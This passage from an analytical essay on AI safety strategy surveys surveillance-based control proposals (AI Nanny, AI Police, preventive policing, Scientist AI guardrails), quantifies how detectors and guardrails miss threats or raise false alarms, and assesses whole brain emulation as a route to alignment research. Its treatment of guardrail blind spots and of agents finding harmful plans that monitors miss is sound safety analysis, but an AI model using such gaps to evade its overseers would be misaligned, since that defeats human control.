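The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a much more powerful guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* His nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would draw on surveillance systems worldwide and control factories, buildings, self-driving cars and a huge force of robots. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its preset goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would also have to stop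 technologies that threatened its mission, help abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel (2012) also considers a nanny that permanently prevents runaway growth in machine intelligence.

The 2011 nanny is an intermediate state because it has a 200-year time limit. If researchers solved the remaining problems after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thinks the wait would be bearable because the nanny would keep people alive and comfortable. If researchers had solved nothing after 200 years, they could start the nanny again. To the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw after launch, Goertzel replies "Oops" and offers no remedy.

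This nanny is an agent, so somebody would have to align it before it could give alignment researchers more time. The reference article *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel replies that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it repeatedly redesigns itself is much harder than building one that doesn't redesign itself. That is plausible, but a system that controls the world's robots needs the right goals even if they never change.

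Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, agrees that a superintelligent nanny would bring back the control problem. He proposes using narrow AI instead, which would get its power from access to huge amounts of data rather than from general intelligence. His "AI Police" would identify everyone able to build superintelligence and place monitoring tools in every research centre that might do so. Turchin thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, is most likely to build this system. The service would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, take over the world and set up the surveillance, then ban advanced AI or develop it slowly.

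The takeover is the kind of pivotal act that Critch and Christiano criticise. Turchin calls the plan realistic but finds nothing good in it, because it amounts to war against the whole world by a country that may have misjudged its advantage. He would much prefer a United Nations committee with the power to prevent global risks, but thinks even this would need AI Police.

Bostrom (2019) arrives at worldwide surveillance by a different argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Suppose somebody discovers an easy way for one person to destroy a city. If one person in a million would use it whatever the penalty, there could be about 8,000 attackers, and punishing them afterwards would not save civilisation. The authorities would have to stop people while they were still preparing, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and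 microphones. AI flags suspicious behaviour to a human officer, who reviews the recording and can send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Preventive policing is meant for individuals and small groups. Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a different kind of problem, in which states or other powerful actors have strong reasons to take the risk. A government that watches its citizens perfectly can still break an agreement, so controlling the race also requires a way to restrain governments.

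Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed non-agentic predictor, would work on a much smaller scale. As a guardrail, it would check another AI's proposed actions before they take effect. In the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

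Suppose an agent asks to delete some old backups, and a rule forbids destroying data that people need. The risk of a violation is 0.5% on a lenient reading of the rule and 6% on a strict one. The chance of violating at least one reading is therefore at least 6%, so a 1% threshold would block the deletion. Bengio and colleagues would start by adapting existing language models for this job, and later replace them with a system trained from scratch.

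| Proposal | What it watches | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | The whole world | The AI, under preset goals | The AI, through robots and other machines |
| Narrow AI Nanny | AI researchers and research centres worldwide | The dominant government | That government's forces |
| Preventive policing | Everyone, continuously | Human officers, after an AI alert | Police |
| Scientist AI guardrail | One AI system | A preset risk threshold | Software that blocks the action |

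The guardrail and preventive policing are the closest to a detector without goals. A detector for a single data centre would be between them in scale. It would suit a slowdown in which inspectors already know where most of the chips are.

### From evidence to response

A detector watching one AI system needs the text the system produces and the actions it requests. In a data centre, a detector could read job records, staff messages, and the traffic that inspectors' network taps collect. A worldwide search for covert projects would also need sales records, data on electricity use, and perhaps data on researchers' movements and conversations.

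Detection is easier when the rule concerns actions that software can observe. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study programs that check a language model's output before anyone uses it. They prove that if the model can produce any text, a checker can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always work out whether a given output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every possible program. A checker that blocked every harmful program would also block infinitely many harmless ones.

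The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate for checkers in ordinary use. Software that can see and stop every action of a running program can still perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. A data centre could therefore block every attempt by an agent to start a training run, without judging in advance whether the agent's code is dangerous. Someone would first have to choose the right actions to ban.

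An alarm threshold that allows only a low risk per action can still allow a large total risk. If a guardrail permits any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and the AI it monitors takes 10 million actions a day just below that limit, the AI could cause nearly ten serious harms a day on average. A safer rule would limit the total risk over a week or a year, though the guardrail would then have to account for how separate actions combine.

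People would have to judge alarms about a laboratory or a covert project. As an alternative to officers, Bostrom suggests sending an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forwarding it to the authorities if at least ten think it needs investigation. These citizens might recognise preparations for a bombing, but few could tell a forbidden training run from a lawful one. Specialists would therefore have to judge most alarms about AI, and many of these specialists would have worked for the companies under suspicion.

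The response could range from blocking one output to raiding a building. Small responses are easy to automate and reverse, and a guardrail that wrongly blocks a file deletion does little damage. A raid on a foreign laboratory could start a war, so governments would want much better evidence before ordering one.

### How often a detector may fail

Suppose developers make 20 serious attempts a year to build a forbidden AI, and the detector catches each with probability p. Over ten years they make 200 attempts, and the chance of catching them all is p²⁰⁰. That chance is about 13% for a detector that catches 99% of attempts, and about 82% for one that catches 99.9%.

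| Share of attempts caught | No misses in 3 years | No misses in 10 years | No misses in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 13% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 94% | 82% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 98% | 67% |

A detector good enough for a short pause could therefore be hopeless for the 200 years that Goertzel has in mind. Limits on chips could help by leaving fewer people able to try. With two attempts a year instead of 20, the detector that catches 99% has an 82% chance of catching every attempt for a decade. With 20 attempts a year, a detector would need to miss only 0.1% to do as well. The calculation is somewhat harsh because it assumes that every missed project succeeds, when some would fail for technical reasons or come to light later.

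It also assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one project's escape doesn't change the next project's chance of escaping. But real detectors have blind spots that can hide many projects. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the detector has a blind spot hiding every attempt, and that otherwise it catches them all. Each attempt still has a 99% chance of discovery, and the average number of misses is still two. But the chance of catching every attempt in the decade is now 99%, and there is a 1% chance of missing all 200. Developers may also copy the methods of projects that escape, which would make later attempts more dangerous.

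Combining several kinds of evidence can make up for a mediocre detector. If power data, job records and whistleblowers would each reveal 90% of attempts, together they would reveal 99.9%, again assuming their failures are independent. But a small project on ordinary hardware might escape the power data and job records for the same reason, so the true figure would probably be lower.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If the detector checks 10 million computing runs a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of them, it produces 1,000 false alarms daily. If each takes one investigator a working day to check, the agency would need 1,000 investigators on duty every day. Over a year, they would check 365,000 false alarms to find about 20 serious attempts, assuming each attempt showed up as a single run. Investigators who go months without finding anything might stop looking carefully.

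The agency could pass every alarm to a second, slower detector that dismisses 99% of the false ones. That would leave ten false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate properly. But if the second detector dismissed 1% of the real attempts, the two together would catch only 98%, and the chance of catching every attempt for a decade would fall from 13% to 2%.

An official target of "no dangerous AI" leaves this choice between missed attempts and false alarms unstated. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules specify which errors they tolerate, how often, under what conditions of use and against what kind of adversary. They also want accountable people to have the information, authority and time to overrule or suspend a system, and an officer who must approve 200 alarms a day does not have the time.

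False alarms could also harm safety research. For example, researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive so they can learn how AI becomes deceptive. A detector might reasonably flag this work, but blocking it would slow the research that the intermediate state is supposed to allow. Researchers could register such experiments in advance, though a covert project might then register a false description.

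### Keeping up with what it watches

Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Otherwise the AI might find a harmful plan that looks harmless to the guardrail. Recent evidence suggests that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* that Goertzel's nanny would be much harder to build than ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, more intelligent ordinary AI would already exist. One breakaway project could also cause a catastrophe before the nanny was finished. A huge coordinated project might get ahead of all the others, but Chalmers doubts that the necessary cooperation is feasible. Goertzel compares the finished nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, but this assumes that the nanny is built before more intelligent AI,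 which Chalmers disputes.

Scientist AI faces the same problem if companies keep putting most of their effort into agents. A slowdown would help, because a cap on agents' capabilities would give the makers of detectors a fixed target. Governments could go further and forbid companies to release an agent until an equally capable guardrail was available. Companies that wanted to sell better agents would then have a reason to invest in guardrails.

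Whether a detector must be as capable as the AI it polices also depends on what it is looking for. A guardrail that judges a superintelligent agent's plan may have to understand strategies that no person has thought of. But a detector looking for a forbidden project that has not yet trained its model only has to outwit the people running the project and whatever AI they already have. Chips use the same amount of electricity however intelligent the model they are training. Detection is therefore most promising early, when the evidence consists of buildings, purchases and staff. Once a highly capable agent is running, a detector is much less likely to recognise everything the agent might do.

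### Acting on a warning

A detector that only estimates probabilities depends on others to respond, and they may be slow. MIRI's draft treaty gives an accused country five days to explain itself, but a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden training run in 28 hours, so even an immediate and accurate warning would come too late. Governments would need to agree in advance on quick, temporary responses, such as stopping a suspicious job while inspectors investigate.

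Governments may also lack the will to act. Carlsmith notes that they could in principle already pause AI without help from AI. If their reluctance is the main obstacle, better monitoring may not change much. It could still help governments that want a slowdown but do not trust each other, because reliable warnings would make cheating riskier.

The rivals would also have to trust the detector. Each could run its own on the same sealed evidence, so neither would have to rely on an AI that the other had trained. An alarm from either detector would trigger an investigation. If each detector caught 99% of attempts and their misses were independent, together they would catch 99.99%, but they could raise up to twice as many false alarms as one detector. Detectors trained on similar data could miss the same attempts, however, and a country might program its detector to raise false alarms to harass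 its rival.

Automatic responses would remove the delay. A program that stops a job whenever the estimated risk passes 1% does not make the predictor an agent, because people have fixed both the limit and the response. But with 1,000 false alarms a day, it would stop 1,000 lawful jobs a day. More ambitious responses would need planning. To shut down a hidden laboratory whose staff are moving equipment and copying files, a system would have to choose among many actions and revise its plan as the staff reacted. Such a system would be an agent, with the same alignment problem as Goertzel's nanny.

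Bengio and colleagues accept that treaties cannot completely prevent someone from turning a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and that a safe, agentic superintelligence might eventually be the only adequate defence. They would use Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build one. On this view, policing by non-agentic AI is meant for the period before rogue AI becomes too powerful for people to stop.

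### The danger of watching everyone

Bostrom lists several ways worldwide surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone else. People who believed that everything they said was on record might become timid and conventional. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom concludes that the possibility of very destructive technologies counts in favour of surveillance, but not that surveillance would be worth these risks.

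Turchin adds that highly centralised systems often fail to monitor the people who run them. The officials in charge of the AI Police would be best placed to start a forbidden project or use the system for private profit. Goertzel considers whether an AI nanny's developers might secretly program it to obey only them. He thinks an open, international and democratic project would reduce this danger, but offers no way to eliminate it.

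The simplest reply is to watch less. A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* doubts that prevention requires an Orwellian world state, because computer manufacturing already passes through a few narrow bottlenecks. For AI, this argument is strong as long as dangerous systems need thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors can then watch data centres and leave private homes alone. It weakens as better methods reduce the number of chips required. Carlsmith warns against planning mainly for a world in which anyone can turn an old phone into a superintelligence, because such planning leads towards highly coercive and centralised government.

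*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This reduces the risk from terrorism much more than the risk from misaligned AI, which a well-meaning developer could build by mistake. The people to worry about include everyone who can build such a system and is confident that it would be safe.

Where surveillance is unavoidable, its designers can limit what anyone learns from it, an approach Bostrom calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would receive only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and other details removed where possible. A non-agentic detector fits this design well because it could read all the records inside a sealed facility and release nothing unless it raised an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of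 0.01%, people would see the records of only one in every 10,000 lawful runs.

This protects privacy only while the detector searches just for illegal AI projects. A government could retrain it to find journalists' sources or political opponents in the same data. The independent parties would therefore need to control changes to the detector as well as access to its results, and to check that the version in use was the one they had approved. Bostrom acknowledges that even a well-run system might inspire imitations elsewhere that lack these protections.

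Bostrom also considers building the system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. A reliable system would take years to build, while a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. The drawback is what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government would inherit everything it needed for oppression. He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a hastier and more dangerous one during a crisis. This is a better argument for preparing to monitor data centres than for putting cameras on everyone, because a network tap in a data centre would be of little use for following people through the streets.

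## How close whole brain emulation is

Monitoring can help hold back dangerous AI, but it does not speed up safety work. Whole brain emulation might, if computer models of particular people's brains could do alignment research. Nobody has yet emulated any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. The report distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't, because it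 would reproduce the processes in the brain that wrote the diary.

### From a living brain to a running model

With present methods, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in the living brain, often using proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They also switch some neurons on or off with light to see what effect each has.
2. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.
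3. Electron microscopes photograph the slices in enough detail to show synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other.
4. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is known as proofreading. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
5. Researchers infer how each cell and connection behaves. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly and quickly they affect each other.
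6. A computer runs the model, ideally connected to a simulated or robotic body.
7. Researchers compare the model's activity and behaviour with recordings of the original.

Slicing destroys the brain, so researchers have to finish the recordings before they begin the map.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the first detailed plan. They listed levels of detail at which a model might copy a brain, and estimated the computing power that a human brain would need at each. They then projected when a computer costing $1 million would be powerful enough. Five of the levels show the range:

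| Level of detail | What the model follows | Operations per second | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
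| Single molecules | Random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected that emulation would require a level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Estimates of the computing power needed vary by a factor of ten million across that range, and nobody has resolved the uncertainty since. The roadmap's price forecast was too optimistic. The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second appeared in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

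Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to whole brain emulation if the models of neurons are fairly simple. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, the 86 billion in a human brain would take at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. That would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025, far fewer than the biggest AI data centres contain. Moving signals between so many chips quickly enough would be harder than doing the calculations.

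### What researchers have mapped

The table gives the data that images of each brain would take up at a resolution of 10 nanometres.

| Brain or sample | Neurons | Synapses | Image data (terabytes) | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 5,000 between neurons | 4–12 | About ten complete |
| Fruit fly brain | About 140,000 | Over 50 million | 80 | Complete |
| 1 mm³ of mouse cortex (MICrONS, 2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million | 2,000 | Traced by software, with a small fraction proofread |
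| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | Hundreds of billions | 1 million | 0.2% traced |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | Roughly 100 trillion | 2–2.8 billion | 0.00007% imaged |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain but about ten times as many synapses, so neuron counts understate how much harder mammal brains are to map. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

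Tracing neurons has become much cheaper. The original worm diagram, published in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, made a similar estimate for the mouse, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*.

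Newer AI tools make about a tenth as many important errors as older ones, or fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues think this reduces the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre samples. If this held for a whole mouse brain, its connectome would cost around $400–600 million.

### Two predictions from fly wiring

A complete wiring diagram is useful for emulation only if researchers can work out from it what the brain does. Two experiments on fruit flies suggest that they sometimes can.

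*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models about 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, loses charge over time, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical the sender is thought to release determines whether it excites or inhibits the receiver. The model's only adjustable number is the effect of a single synapse.

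Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. With the real wiring, the motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They had tuned the model using this response, so their tests on other neurons are stronger evidence.

In one such test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in the model and then, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend the proboscis, and ten did. Four other types also did, contrary to the model's predictions. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been correct for 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this test.

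Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had associated with attraction would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed this. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a grooming neuron it connects to directly.

The model failed where wiring alone was not enough to predict what a neuron does. It wrongly predicted that one neuron was unnecessary for feeding, and that neuron appears to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from a synapse. Every model neuron is silent until stimulated, so the model misses cases in which one neuron works by quieting another that is normally active. It also leaves out hunger, learning, the shapes of neurons and direct electrical connections between them.

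In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of how flies see motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They took the connections from wiring data but did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong its synapses are, which left 734 unknown numbers. They estimated these by training the model to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies. They did this 50 times and compared the ten best versions with 26 earlier studies of real neurons.

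Together, the ten versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light or to dark. They also identified the fly's main motion-detecting neurons. Both the detailed wiring and the training mattered. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted responses to light and dark well but predicted the direction of motion poorly. Training with only a rough diagram of which cell types connect also gave poor predictions.

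Lappalainen and colleagues' model covers only one of the fly visual system's tasks. It does not represent any individual fly, because they combined two partial diagrams and repeated the pattern across the eye.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete brain emulation was controlling a virtual body. Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

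Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. Eon combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model and Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model with an existing virtual body. The brain model receives taste and touch signals, and every 15 milliseconds a handful of its output neurons signal the body to walk, turn, groom or feed. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate flies, move the legs. Eon set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and it calls the visual activity "decorative" because that activity barely influences what the virtual fly does.

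The brain model therefore helps determine when the fly walks, but not how. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares the model to a switch that triggers ready-made routines. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. In that case, the demonstration would not test how the model selects actions either.

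The model also lacks the fly's nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents a wiring diagram of the brain and cord together, and finds that the neurons driving each body part are influenced mainly by sensors in the same part. Eon's model therefore omits much of the circuitry that controls walking.

Two weeks after the video, a University of Washington team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist and co-author of the visual model, told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded that the company's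 fly is "not a full blown copy".

Reviewers of *The digital sphinx*, the paper on the worm experiment, noted that the team had not tried a random or shuffled network for comparison. The worm's wiring may also have helped with walking, because worms move rhythmically. The training Eon describes differs from the worm experiment's, so the two are not exactly equivalent. Still, the experiment shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain emulation is faithful.

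### What holds up each step

AI can speed up some parts of the work much more than others.

| Step | Main obstacle | What AI can speed up | What depends on laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | No method captures individual spikes from 90% of any animal's neurons | Analysis of the recordings | Better sensors and microscopes, and experiments on live animals |
| Preserve | Chemicals must reach all of a large brain before it decays | Very little | Tests on large brains |
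| Scan | Electron microscopes are slow | Choosing which areas need the finest images | Building and running many more microscopes |
| Trace | Proofreading | Most of the work | Labels that make pieces of the same neuron easier to match |
| Infer | Few datasets show activity and wiring in the same animal | Fitting models to data | Measuring how cells respond and which molecules they contain |
| Run | Memory and links between chips | Software and chip design | Little |
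| Test | No agreed standard | Comparing many runs with recordings | Recordings of the original |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that AI can help most with proofreading and that, after that, physical scanning limits progress. Wellcome's plan for imaging a mouse brain would use 20 microscopes for about five years. A human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data, so scanning it in five years by the same method would take 40,000 to 56,000 microscopes. At Wellcome's prices, imaging alone would cost $400–840 billion.

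More microscopes would make scanning faster, so it is limited largely by money. A better method, such as expansion microscopy, could also lower the cost. It swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it can also label particular proteins. It has already imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopy can, but not yet in enough detail to trace all the wiring.

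Money is less helpful for learning how neurons behave. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, roughly 1% of the brain, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording a whole mammalian brain cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to measure everything in small animals, learn the rules by which structure determines activity, and apply them to larger brains. Nobody knows whether rules learned from flies and fish will apply to human brains.

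The worm shows how difficult this step can be. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, but when they activated its neurons one by one and measured the effects on others, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from what the wiring suggested. This is partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Another team trained models on the recorded activity of 284 worms and could predict about 15 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting two minutes ahead this way would take about 8,400 worms. AI could design those experiments and analyse the results within days, but researchers would still have to record the worms.

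### Forecasts and plans

Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In 2011, the researcher Dalrymple, who had started a project to simulate a nematode worm, expected to be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Dalrymple abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem remained unsolved in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025). The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate mammalian brains, and the European Union later included related goals in its Human Brain Project, which had about €1 billion in funding over a decade. The work produced useful data and tools, but several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder than expected.

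Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to a March 2026 article, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. That timeline is hard to reconcile with the state of brain mapping. Mouse projects under way in 2025 aimed to map samples of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain, and Wellcome allowed about five years for imaging alone. Even for the worm, a 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs still had no published budget by 2025.

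The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts human brain emulation in a few decades. If AI research continues at its present pace, superintelligence will almost certainly come first. The Plan A team's estimates imply only about a 25% chance that its slowdown would last 20 years, so a plan that relies on emulation needs either an unusually durable agreement or much faster neuroscience. AI short of superintelligence could provide some of that speedup, especially if it found cheaper ways to scan brains and ran automated laboratories.

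### Knowing whether the person is still there

Good performance on a task would not prove that an emulation worked. In some versions of Lappalainen and colleagues' model, one type of motion-detecting neuron preferred the opposite direction from the one it prefers in real flies. These versions' average error on the task was only 0.4% higher than that of the correct versions, so someone who looked only at task performance could easily have missed the mistake.

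Carboncopies would therefore compare the patterns and rhythms of activity inside the model with those of the living brain, during a task and at rest. It also asks whether the model contains the memories of a particular individual. Zanichelli and colleagues would add controlled disturbances. For instance, if silencing a neuron stops an animal from feeding, silencing the corresponding neuron in the emulation should have the same effect.

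Flies could provide an early test of whether an emulation reproduces the traits of an individual animal. Even genetically identical flies differ in their behavior, such as a tendency to turn left or right that persists for days. Researchers could measure this tendency in 20 flies, map each brain, and ask a team that had not seen the measurements to predict each fly's preference from its emulation. Guessing would get about ten right. A later experiment could teach each animal something different and check whether its emulation showed what that animal had learned.

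Such tests would be much harder to run on a person. Doctors can record individual neurons only in tiny regions of some patients' brains, so there would be little neural activity to compare with the emulation's. Confidence in a human emulation would have to come mostly from success with animals and from the emulation's behaviour. Before death, the person could solve problems, describe private memories and make difficult choices on two separate occasions. People are not perfectly consistent, so the emulation's answers should differ from the person's about as much as the person's two sets differ from each other.

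Abilities would be easier to check than motives, because researchers could test whether a mathematician's emulation can prove new theorems. Motives depend partly on things that current brain models mostly omit, such as hormones, arousal and slow chemical signals. An emulation might therefore keep someone's knowledge and skill but lose their patience or their concern for other people. It might also use its memories to answer questions as the original would have, without sharing the feelings behind those answers.

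Rare faults would be hard to find. If an emulation acted out of character in 1% of important situations, testers would need about 300 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter. A person who behaved well as an ordinary individual might behave differently after being copied a thousand times and given control of a laboratory, and testing the original person could not show how.

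## Emulated people as alignment researchers

A working emulation would help with AI safety mainly by adding researchers. Carlsmith describes human alignment researchers as "too scarce and slow", and emulation could address both problems. A laboratory could copy a good researcher many times and run the copies faster than a living brain. The argument for doing so makes four claims:

1. Laboratories can copy emulations and speed them up.
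2. More and faster research of the kind people do would solve alignment.
3. Emulations can arrive before misaligned superintelligence.
4. Emulations keep the motives of the people they copy.

The last claim is the main reason to prefer emulations to AI that does the same research. Carlsmith counts an emulation as human labour only if it is faithful enough to keep human motives, and he would treat a less faithful one as AI.

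### Copies and speed

A laboratory that ran 1,000 copies of a researcher at ten times human speed would get 10,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagines emulations that run 1,000 times faster than people. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. A developer with that lead and those emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to spend on safety.

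These totals are too high if researchers have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project would take 1,000 people ten years at ordinary speed, and its experiments take the same amount of time however fast the researchers think.

| Share of the ten years spent waiting | Length of project at 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 4 days |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1 year |
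| 20% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |

Alignment experiments mostly run on computers, which do not speed up when the researchers do. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, emulating them at ten times human speed would less than double the pace of their work. To these emulations, a one-month training run would seem to last ten months. Salamon sees this as an advantage because emulations would have more time to keep track of the AI they were testing. Emulation would speed up theoretical work the most and the study of large models the least.

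A thousand copies of one person also share that person's assumptions. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guesses that only 10 to 20 people have ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them began from similar starting points. The commenter compares them to the physicists of the late 1800s who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. A thousand different people might achieve more than a thousand copies of the best one, but the laboratory would have to scan a thousand brains instead of one.

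Estimates of how fast emulated people could think vary widely. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) reports that the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to think about 1,000 times faster than people. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects no more than about five times. It estimates that each emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Running 1,000 emulations for a year would therefore cost $175–700 billion, or $35–140 million per researcher-year of work at five times human speed. This cost is a bigger obstacle than the speed limit. If researchers spend 20% of a ten-year project waiting for things that emulation can't speed up, the project would take 3.6 years at five times human speed and two years at 1,000 times.

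### Whether more research would solve alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares doubt that people with today's abilities can solve alignment. MIRI reports that both think humanity should stop trying for now, enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them, and leave the problem to the smarter people this produces.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they want researchers slightly more able than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people, they argue, might notice when they were fooling themselves and expect success only when they were going to succeed. Alchemists often believed they had found a way to make gold, and could not tell that belief from real knowledge. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but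 a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone.

If this is right, fast copies of today's best researcher might reach the wrong answer sooner. Extra time helps people check their work, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake that every copy tends to make. The commenter on MIRI's update is more hopeful and thinks unenhanced people might solve alignment within ten years, because conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly.

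A laboratory could also try to make the emulations smarter. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes training thousands of copies in different ways and starting the next round from the best performers. The laboratory could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to cause impairment or mental illness, and Salamon warns that edited brains can quickly become inhuman. Enhancement could therefore damage the human motives that made emulation attractive.

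Emulations might also help by showing researchers what human values are. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* suggests that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature enough to make alignment possible. According to the LessWrong memo, emulations would probably not reveal much about values that researchers could not learn more easily from living people and language models.

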